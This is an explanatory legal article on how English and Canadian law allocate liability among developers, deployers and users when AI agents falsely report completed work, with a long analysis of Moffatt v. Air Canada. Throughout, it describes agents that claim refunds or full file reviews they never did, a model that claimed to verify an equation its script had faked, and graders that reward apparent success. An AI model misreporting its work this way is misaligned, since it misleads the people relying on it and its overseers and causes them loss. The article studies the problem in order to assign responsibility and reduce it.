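# Responsibility of developers, deployers and users for an AI agent's false reports

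## What a false agent report is and who is involved

An AI agent is a computer program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks as well as producing text. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a plain language model to a copilot, which drafts content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and acts on it through other software with little human oversight. Businesses use agents to serve customers, and programmers use them to write or repair whole pieces of software. When the work ends, the agent usually writes a message describing what it did, and this message is often the only information the reader has about the work.

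An AI agent sometimes makes a false report, such as saying that a refund was paid when it wasn't or that it checked files it never opened, and someone loses money by acting on it. The legal question is whether the loss should fall on the company that built the model, the business that deployed the agent, the person who gave it instructions, or the person who believed the report. Few such disputes have reached the courts, and most of the decided cases concern chatbots that gave wrong information, not agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. For now, the answer has to come largely from older rules on careless statements, fraud, contract and consumer protection.

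The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms of July 2026 is a detailed guide to those rules. Six barristers wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It covers the private law of England and Wales on unintended harm. It does not bind courts, but in *AI and liability* (2026) Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

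### From tool call to message

An agent acts through tools, which are small programs that the model can start by writing the program's name and the details it needs. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for an agent that serves airline customers in a simulation. Some only read the airline's records, for instance to look up a reservation or a flight's status. Others change the records by booking, canceling, moving a passenger to another flight or issuing a certificate. One passes the customer to a human.

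Suppose a customer asks for a different flight. The model writes a tool call that names the reservation and the new flight. The airline's software runs the call and sends back a result, which may be an error. The model then makes another call or writes to the customer. Only the calls can change the database. The model composes its message to the customer in the same way as any other text, so nothing ensures that it matches the results.

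An agent's report can differ from what happened in several ways. The model may never make the call that would change the record. The call may fail, and the model may write as though it had worked. Or the call may succeed but do less than the message claims. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found the first pattern among coding agents that handled tasks such as shopping and payments. In these cases, the agents looked up records, changed none of them, and marked the task a success.

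Advani calls the mismatch "false success" and contrasts it with "honest failure", where the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands the customer to a person. The booking is unchanged in both cases, but a customer who knows about the failure can call the airline. After a false success, the customer has been told that all is well and has no reason to call, and there is no crash or refusal to alert anyone.

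She also cannot check at the time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, places the same restriction on the customer: only tool calls can read or change the database, and the customer never sees what passes between the agent and its tools. In real life, the airline holds the database and any log of the tool calls. Keeping no log would not necessarily help the airline, because English courts can draw inferences where a defendant's failure to keep records helped to leave the facts uncertain, according to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the UKJT statement.

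### Three kinds of false statement

An **action claim** is a statement that the agent did something, such as changing a booking, paying a refund or sending a form. One can test it by comparing the agent's message with the record that the action should have changed. This is usually simple. An airline's accounts can show whether it paid a refund, even though the opacity that worries lawyers who write about AI may make it impossible to find out why the model wrote that it had.

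Some action claims are harder to judge because the agent did part of what it described. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A programmer reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist before anything tried to use them. The programmer restarted the server, met the same errors and objected. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. Although the agent had made the edit, its report counts as false because it presented the job as fully done.

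A **coverage claim** is a statement about how much the agent checked, such as "I reviewed every file." In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such claims by giving agents sets of files to review and comparing the agents' reports with the record of what they had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. When an agent had missed files, they classified its report as an explicit overclaim if it asserted a complete review, an admission if it disclosed the gap, or an omission if it did not mention the gap. This classification does not require judging what the agent "intended" or whether its review reached the right conclusions.

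Omissions are awkward for the law because the civil wrongs discussed later depend on a false statement, and every sentence in a report with an omission may be true. But each agent in the study had been prompted to say how it scoped its review, so a reader who finds no caveat will assume there was no gap. Lawyers have long accepted that a half-truth can mislead as well as a lie can. Someone misled by an omission therefore has a legal argument, though a weaker one than someone misled by an outright false claim.

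A **policy statement**, such as "You can claim the discount after you travel," describes the business's rules. If the rules do not allow this, the statement is wrong, but the agent has not claimed to do anything. This was the error in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known chatbot case. A customer can often check a policy statement against the business's published terms, and the business can argue that she should have done so. That argument is much weaker for an action claim, because the record is in the airline's own systems. A coverage claim falls between these cases when the recipient is a programmer who could open the log or the files but delegated the work to avoid having to do so.

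Strictly, a false report is an action claim or coverage claim that work was done, or done in full, when it was not. Some research terms are broader. Yang and colleagues count claims that the agent's records contradict and also claims that the records don't support, which may be true. Measured rates of false reporting may therefore include some true claims.

### The airline example

Advani opens with an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and processed a $686 refund to her card, but the database records neither. The rest of the story is hypothetical. The customer believes the message and does not contact the airline again. She spends money expecting the refund, which does not arrive, and her bank charges her a $35 overdraft fee. When she finds that her booking has not changed, she requests the change again, but it now costs $120 more.

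Her complaint has two separate parts. The $686 depends on the fare rules. If they entitled her to a refund, the airline owed her the money before the agent wrote anything, and the false message only hid that the airline had not paid. Otherwise, the message described a refund she was never owed. The other $155 arose because she relied on the message. If the agent had reported that it could not make the change, she could have called the airline the same day, paid the earlier price and stayed within her balance.

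The $155 is also pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Common-law courts have been more cautious about compensating it than about compensating physical injury, at least when the claim is for negligence rather than fraud or breach of contract. Most false reports will cause pure economic loss, so this caution will matter in most claims.

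### The parties and their roles

Four roles recur in these disputes. The **developer** trains the underlying model and supplies it to others. The **deployer** runs an agent built on the model, under its own name or for its own purposes. The **user** gives the agent its instructions, and the **recipient** reads its report and may act on it. One person can hold several roles. The airline's customer, for example, was both user and recipient because she typed the request and read the answer.

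The roles are divided differently inside a company. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to review every file of a payments service before its release. The agent opens only some of the files but reports that it has reviewed them all. The employee tells a colleague, "Every file has been checked", and the colleague approves the release.

| Role | Airline agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that trained the model | Company that trained the model |
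| Deployer | The airline | The employer |
| User | The customer | The employee |
| Recipient | The customer | The employee, then the colleague |

The colleague never dealt with the agent. He relied on the employee, who repeated the agent's claim as her own and perhaps did not mention where it came from. She was misled and then misled someone else, whereas the airline's customer was only misled. Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim can also pass from one agent to the next before any human reads it, because an agent that resumes a job in a new session depends on records of the earlier work.

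Real supply chains can be longer than the four roles suggest. A software firm may buy access to a model, build a customer-service product on it and sell the product to the airline. The UKJT calls such a firm an application developer and treats it separately from the company that made the model. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, the full list also includes data providers, hosting suppliers and affected third parties. With coding agents the chain can be shorter. Smyth and colleagues ran the eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line programs, so the same company supplied each model and the application around it. A freelance programmer who uses such a program is the deployer, user and first recipient.

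Legal writers often use the word "user" for the business that chose to adopt the AI. Matthew Lavy KC, who led the UKJT's drafting team, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always a user, someone who decided to deploy the AI for a purpose. In the airline example, that description fits the airline, not the customer.

### Contract, civil wrongs and regulatory breaches

In a contract claim, the claimant argues that someone broke a promise made to them. If the terms of the customer's contract with the airline gave her the right to a change and a refund, she can sue on those terms whether or not an agent wrote to her about them. She will not usually have a contract with the developer. The airline will have one with the developer or with the application firm, and the UKJT expects such contracts to settle most of the allocation of responsibility within the supply chain. The statement does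 not seem to address whether the agent's message could itself amend the customer's contract, since Whittaker lists the formation of contracts by AI among the excluded topics.

A tort, the common-law term for a civil wrong, is a breach of a duty that the law imposes without anyone having promised anything. The most general tort is negligence, for which a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Two other torts deal with statements. Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies to their loss. Deceit, the civil form of fraud, requires that the maker meant someone to act on the statement and either knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Because torts need no contract, the customer may have a claim against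 the developer, and the colleague may have a claim against people with whom he had no agreement.

A regulatory breach is a violation of a public rule, such as a ban on misleading consumers. A public authority enforces the rule and may fine the business or order it to stop. This does not necessarily get the customer's $155 back, although some consumer statutes also let individuals sue, so regulatory breaches and private claims can overlap. One false message can lead to all three kinds of proceeding.

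### Why nobody can sue the agent

None of these claims can name the agent as defendant. A defendant needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and own property. Human beings and companies have it. Scholars have asked whether AI systems should have it since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article that Kolt calls seminal, but English law does not grant it to them. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) treats this as the premise of the Taskforce's whole argument: since the system cannot be liable, responsibility has to fall among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it.

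The rule removes a defendant who could not have paid anyway, but it also limits when an employer can be liable. If a human clerk at the airline had carelessly told the customer that the refund had gone through, and this was a civil wrong, the airline could be liable as the clerk's employer even if its managers had not been careless. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. Mishcon de Reya explain that the UKJT concludes that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. In the coding example, vicarious liability is possible only through the employee who repeats the false report. She is a person, so her employer may be liable if she was careless in repeating it.

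The airline's customer can instead argue that the message was the airline's own statement, or that people at the airline were careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. If both arguments fail and the contract does not help her, she bears the $155 loss. Lavy acknowledged to the Law Gazette that consultation on the statement had raised the possibility that a reasonable, non-negligent deployment could cause harm. Lavy also acknowledged that strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of carelessness, does not cover pure software.

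## How often agents report work they did not do

Researchers can measure false reports in tests because they can see records that customers cannot. Two studies from 2026 resemble the airline and coding examples. Advani examined simulated customer-service conversations, and Smyth and colleagues examined file reviews by coding agents. Both studies found false reports often enough that a business should expect some from any agent in regular use, though neither measured how often real customers receive them.

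### Simulated customer service

Advani collected 9,876 conversations from the public results of tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which a program plays the customer. The agents ran on eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and handled airline, retail and telecom requests. After each conversation, the benchmark's software compared the final state of the records with the correct one, and it counted 1,730 failures in total. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message. The agent claimed success in 616, admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753, and used unclear wording in 361.

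False successes were therefore 36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations. An airline can use the 6% to estimate how many of its customers will get a false message. If a customer's request has failed, there is roughly a 36% chance that the agent will tell her it succeeded.

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all conversations |
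|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The rate of false successes varied widely between domains. About one in ten airline and retail conversations ended in a false success, but only 15 of the 4,050 telecom conversations did. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the fix had worked, while in the other two domains only the agent could change the records. Advani suggests that the customer's check suppressed false reports but treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain with such a check and may differ in other ways.

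The models differed widely too. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani inspected the reasoning that the Qwen model writes out before it answers, and found that it tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

These figures come from a single-author workshop paper, and the labels are fairly rough because Advani assigned them using text patterns. A failed conversation counted as a false success if the last message contained wording such as "successfully" or "has been" and nothing that admitted failure. An agent that booked the wrong flight and accurately described that booking would count as a false success even though its report was true. Such mislabeling is probably limited, since human labels on a sample of 200 conversations matched the patterns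 91.5% of the time. It is harder to know whether real customers, who may ask follow-up questions or get angry, would receive false reports at the same rate as simulated ones.

A second test in the same paper avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping, and some of them finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani found that agents had written "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry. This figure isn't comparable with the 36% above, because it leaves out attempts without an entry and comes from older models such as GPT-4o. But it suggests that the customer-service result isn't just a product of how Advani classified polite closing sentences.

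### File reviews by coding agents

The customer-service results mostly concern action claims. To study coverage claims, Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, which has five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a check of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work. Each task involved 100 to 519 files. The researchers confirmed that each of the eight proprietary models could take in the full set of files for any task at once, so those agents could have read every file. They ran each of 12 models 20 times per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

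Under their definition, an agent overclaims when it claims in its final response an action or a level of completion that is contradicted by evidence in its context (the text the model has received, including the results of its tool calls). Neither intent nor the quality of the work matters, so an agent that does an excellent review still overclaims if it lists a file it never opened. A claimant could therefore prove that a report was false using only the log and the final response.

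The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all runs, 55% of reports were misleading and 36% contained an explicit false claim. The 36% figure is safer for legal purposes because it excludes omissions.

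Some of the false claims were extreme. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and reported that it had read the full source code. It missed all four defects the researchers had planted, including one that made the service store and return full payment-card numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In other runs, the agent's words were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which a programmer would probably take to mean that it had opened them all, but it had never opened 85 of them.

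Agents can also report accurately what they have not done. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it described the rest as the main gap in its findings. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that the technology cannot produce accurate reports, though the developer could still argue that it cannot do so in every run.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the rest still needed checking.

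An employer who blames a loss on a false report would have to show that a real review would have prevented it, since agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. If the log shows that the agent never opened the file with the defect, the employer therefore has a good argument that the unread file caused the miss.

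The rates don't carry over to ordinary coding work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They used an AI model to sort the reports on incomplete reviews into false claims, omissions and admissions. When they repeated the sorting eight times, the model classified 91% of the reports the same way every time. That figure measures consistency, not accuracy, although the task was easier than most AI judging because the researchers gave the model a list of the unopened files.

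### What developers have published

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known problems. These cards are useful evidence in a dispute because they record what the developer knew at release.

For its GPT-5.6 system card (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the results with those of GPT-5.5. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. The forecast is uncertain because OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviors at once, and the rates in its simulations typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5.

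The second setting is coding work inside OpenAI. The company lists overclaiming success among the model's misaligned behaviors, most of which it rates as low in severity and rare in absolute terms. It also gives a more serious example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. After someone challenged this, the model found that its script had just filled in the expected answer. OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads the model's written reasoning, concluded that the model knew it had not done the calculation. There is dispute over how much this finding supports a claim of deceit.

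Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases involve overconfidence about facts rather than false reports about work. Smyth and colleagues quote a more directly relevant passage from the same card, which acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that an agent starts to do parts of a job) without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues add that Anthropic's cards for other Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", so the company tests for this problem explicitly.

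According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also documented failures from 886 sessions of its own daily use. In some sessions, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort or presented guesses as facts.

A developer and an outside tester can get very different rates of false reporting for the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, Anthropic's card gives Claude Fable 5 a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. Both numbers may be right, because the tasks differ. A developer therefore can't assume from the 4.6% rate that the problem is solved. Nor is 75% the probability that a particular report was false, and a claimant would find much better evidence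 of that in the log of the run.

Less evidence comes from live use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. The study confirms that false reports occur outside tests, but the percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't measure how often programmers encounter false reports.

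### Causes and who controls them

The most widely suspected cause of false reports is training that rewards the appearance of success, and the developer controls that training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer usually trains it further by having it attempt tasks. A person, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader has only the final report, a convincing false claim can score as well as real work, and admitting a gap may score worse.

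Smyth and colleagues consider a second explanation, that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious jobs. They tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

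Advani's work on AI judges makes this explanation more plausible. Advani asked five models to read customer-service conversations and decide whether the agent had completed the task. Given a false success and a real one, the best judge rated the false one as more doubtful 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise this best score. Between a false success and an honest failure, the judges usually rated the false success as more complete, apparently because they took confident closing language as evidence of completion. A developer that used such judges to grade its agents in training would risk teaching the agents to make false reports.

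Only the developer can change the graders or training tasks, but that may not be enough to prevent false reports. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

Another precaution is to monitor the agent while it runs. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models to estimate the risk that an agent would make a false completion report. When the risk passed a threshold, their system prompted the agent to check its claims against the evidence it had gathered. This reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer has if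 it runs an open model. An airline that buys access to a closed model over the internet doesn't, so only the developer could apply the method there.

Developers can also monitor agents in use. OpenAI reports that it monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behavior whenever external users run it with tools, and that this takes significant computing power. How much a monitor catches depends on what it can read. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with broken tools or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that a monitor limited to the model's reasoning missed some false reports. The reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the failure, but the final message then presented unverified work as done.

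When a main agent repeats a subagent's claims without checking them, responsibility depends on who built the program around the model. For a coding tool that the developer sells, that is the developer. If a software firm or the deployer assembled its own team of agents, that firm decides what the main agent receives from its subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in 600 and forbidding them in the other 600. With subagents, the agents opened an average of 97% of files, compared with 87% without them, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183. Banning subagents would therefore probably do more harm than good. It would be better for the program to give the main agent a list of the files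 each subagent opened, so that it doesn't have to rely on the subagent's summary.

The third cause is that nothing checks the record before the message goes out. In the airline example, the deployer mainly controls this, because the airline owns the database. Its software could look up the booking after each change and hold back any message that doesn't match. The simplest check needs no AI. If the log contains no call to the refund tool, a message saying the agent has processed a refund is false. The same check would catch the AppWorld agents that changed no records. Looking up the record would also catch calls that failed or did only part of the job.

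Where a full check is impractical, an airline could use a cheaper filter. Advani trained a classifier on the wording of labeled conversations. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so a human would still have to review them. It was also much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, so each business would need its own labeled examples. An airline whose only safeguard is an AI model reading transcripts will have trouble showing that it seriously supervises its agent.

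For a coverage claim, the log of what the agent opened is the equivalent of the airline's database. The maker of a coding tool could use ordinary software to measure coverage from this log, as Smyth and colleagues did, and attach a list of unopened files to every report. An employer could do the same if the tool allows users to export the logs.

The deployer also affects the risk by choosing the model and, usually, by writing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before any request. The spread from 13% to 79% in Advani's results suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal, though a business should also compare how often each model fails. OpenAI observed that cheating and fabricated results could become more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. A deployer that tells its agent never to give up can therefore add to a risk that began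 in the developer's training.

Users have the least control, though how much varies with their position. The airline's customer can't see the database or change the agent's instructions, but the employee with the coding agent can split the review into smaller jobs, open the log or check a few files herself. Asking the agent what it covered is a weaker precaution than it seems, because every agent in OverclaimBench was asked this.

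### Whether a false report is foreseeable

A claimant in negligence has to show that her loss was foreseeable. The decided chatbot cases offer limited guidance on false claims of completed work, but by the autumn of 2026 outside researchers had measured such claims in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also written about related failures in their system cards. OpenAI had done so since at least August 2025, when it published the system card that Smyth and colleagues cite for the o3 problem. A developer or deployer would now struggle to argue that a false report was unforeseeable.

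The date of the conduct still matters, because it would be unfair to judge a business by research that had not yet been published. An airline that ran an agent for only a few months from early 2024 could fairly say that none of these studies existed, but one that kept the same agent running through 2026 could have read them or noticed the pattern in the complaints it received.

The tests can't establish the real-world rate, but this doesn't matter much. An airline's agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month would send about 600 false messages at the 6% rate in Advani's data. At a tenth of that rate, it would still send about 60, and the airline could expect some of the customers who received them to lose money, even if it couldn't predict which ones.

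Foreseeability alone doesn't decide a negligence claim, and it can also count against the person who relied on the report. OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6's work as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. A programmer who knows this will find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to accept "I reviewed every file" without checking. The airline's customer is in a stronger position because she has probably never heard of a system card, and reading one would not have let her check the refund.

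## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the deployer's duty of care

To succeed in negligence, a customer must show that the deployer owed her a duty of care and was careless, not just that it could foresee false reports. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ruled on duty and carelessness for the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims quickly and informally. Lawyers who write about chatbots usually start with his short decision, although it concerns a wrong policy statement and not a false claim of completed work.

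### The chatbot's answer and the airline's defense

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

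The words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in the case are Canadian dollars). Rivers had no evidence that anyone mentioned late applications on the call. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

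Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, the day before the flight home, and Air Canada refused it. Rivers did not discuss whether the application was in time for the second ticket. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

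Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that terms in its tariff, the airline's published conditions, protected it, and that it was not liable for what the chatbot had written. Rivers wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. He concluded that it was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and he called this a remarkable submission. Law firms such as McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, present this now-famous claim as the airline's own, but the phrase comes from Rivers.

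### How Moffatt met the five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term negligent misrepresentation, but Rivers treated the complaint as a claim for it. He took the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. A claimant must prove five things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
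3. The defendant made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. The duty required the airline to take reasonable care that its representations were accurate and not misleading.

Nobody seriously disputed that the chatbot's answer was misleading, since the airline's website contradicted it and an employee had admitted this. Rivers also had to find that the statement was Air Canada's. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He did not need to use the other ways courts can attribute a system's words to a company.

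On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. His reasons were that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons for a customer to trust the chatbot, but they don't identify anything the airline did carelessly.

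On the fourth element, Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. On loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt's conduct supported this, since he had asked about the discount before booking and pursued it for months afterwards.

Air Canada could not rely on its tariff because it described the terms without producing a copy. Rivers held that a sophisticated litigant should know that this is not enough.

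### The award

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position that Moffatt would have been in without the misrepresentation, so he compared the price of the tickets with the bereavement rate. Air Canada was best placed to give evidence of that rate but gave none. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 figure from the phone call. He then added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would also have paid.

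He made two arithmetic errors of $10 each. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also added a $380 fare, $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax and got $474.23 instead of $464.23.

| | Tribunal's figure | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Vancouver to Toronto at the bereavement rate | $474.23 | $464.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver at the bereavement rate | $505.25 | $505.25 |
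| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both errors favored the airline. Moffatt had used the right total and asked for $880.36, the difference between $1,640.36 and two fares of $380, but Rivers wrongly reduced this to $870.36 before making his own calculation. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers did not deduct a $200 coupon the airline had offered, because nothing showed that Moffatt had accepted it.

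### What the decision does not establish

A small-claims decision does not bind the courts, and this one contains little reasoning that could persuade them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email that started a discussion among academic lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and said it analyzed the problem "only rather superficially". Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, notes that tribunal member Rivers cited no authority for his finding that the airline owed a duty.

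The finding that Air Canada was careless is the least explained part of the decision. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets how brief the explanation is. He suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, then argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Air Canada offered no such evidence and did not explain how the chatbot worked.

The chatbot probably wasn't a language model. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. McMillan suggests that it may have matched keywords to prepared answers, one of which was out of date. If so, someone at the airline or its supplier wrote the false sentence or failed to update it when the policy changed. Carelessness is easier to infer from such a mistake than from a false sentence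 composed by a model.

Some lawyers in the email discussion thought the technology made no difference. Low (2024), replying to Hedley, wrote that a business may make representations with any technology it likes but should expect to be liable if they prove false. Matthew Hoyle, a barrister whose message appears in a later reply by Enman-Beech (2024), compared the chatbot to a page of frequently asked questions that displays wrong information because of a software error. Both arguments are convincing reasons to treat the chatbot's statement as the business's own. But a claimant must still prove carelessness, and a business could publish a wrong page despite taking reasonable care.

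The airline's defense may also have been weak because of the tribunal's rules. Daly (2024), another participant, noted that the tribunal generally doesn't allow lawyers to appear and that an employee represented Air Canada. In the same exchange, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the airline had borrowed its argument from defamation law, where some courts have held that Google is not responsible for search results that no human reviewed. A better-prepared defendant could develop that argument and also produce its tariff, including rule 110D, which Enman-Beech identifies as the term that conflicted with the chatbot's answer.

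### The false refund message

The customer in the airline example received a message that the agent had changed her booking and refunded $686, when it had done neither. Her relationship with the airline is the same as Moffatt's, so she could rely on Rivers's reasoning on duty. An English court would require more because her $155 loss is purely economic. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a summary of the UKJT's January 2026 draft, explains that a duty of care for such loss requires a special relationship, in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. She has a good argument that the airline assumed responsibility to her, since it gave the agent control of her booking and knew that she would act on the agent's reports.

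*When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) also describes English law's rules on false statements that induce a contract. Moffatt's case would fit those rules because he bought tickets on the strength of the chatbot's answer. The refund customer had already bought her ticket when the message arrived, so her claim would probably have to be in negligence. Reports of completed work usually come after the contract, as this one did.

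The airline's records will prove that the message was false. The customer can't open those records, so reliance is also easier to show than in *Moffatt*, where the correct information was one click away from the wrong answer. A card refund can take days to arrive, so an unchanged bank balance the next morning wouldn't alert her either.

The airline has a better argument about the flight change. Many airlines send a new itinerary or show current bookings in an online account, and it could say that she should have looked. Rivers's answer to Air Canada would help her, because she too could ask why a customer must check one part of an airline's service against another. Sookman argued in National Magazine that it may be unreasonable to rely on an AI that one knows to be unreliable. That objection has some force for general advice, which a person can look up elsewhere, but she had no other way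 to find out whether the refund had gone through.

If a court thought she should have checked, it could find her partly at fault (contributory negligence) and reduce her damages. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that this is less likely for a non-commercial user than for a commercial one.

Her damages for the false report are $155, the sum of the $120 price rise and the $35 overdraft fee that an accurate message would have let her avoid. She must show that she would have called the airline that day and that the lower price was still available.

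This calculation excludes the $686. If the fare rules entitled her to it, the airline owes it under the contract, and she doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless.

*Moffatt* is weak authority for making an airline pay a refund that exists only in an agent's message. The award roughly matched the discount that the chatbot had described, but Air Canada actually offered that discount to people who applied in time. On Enman-Beech's account, Moffatt lost the difference in fares because the chatbot's answer led Moffatt to buy tickets without applying first.

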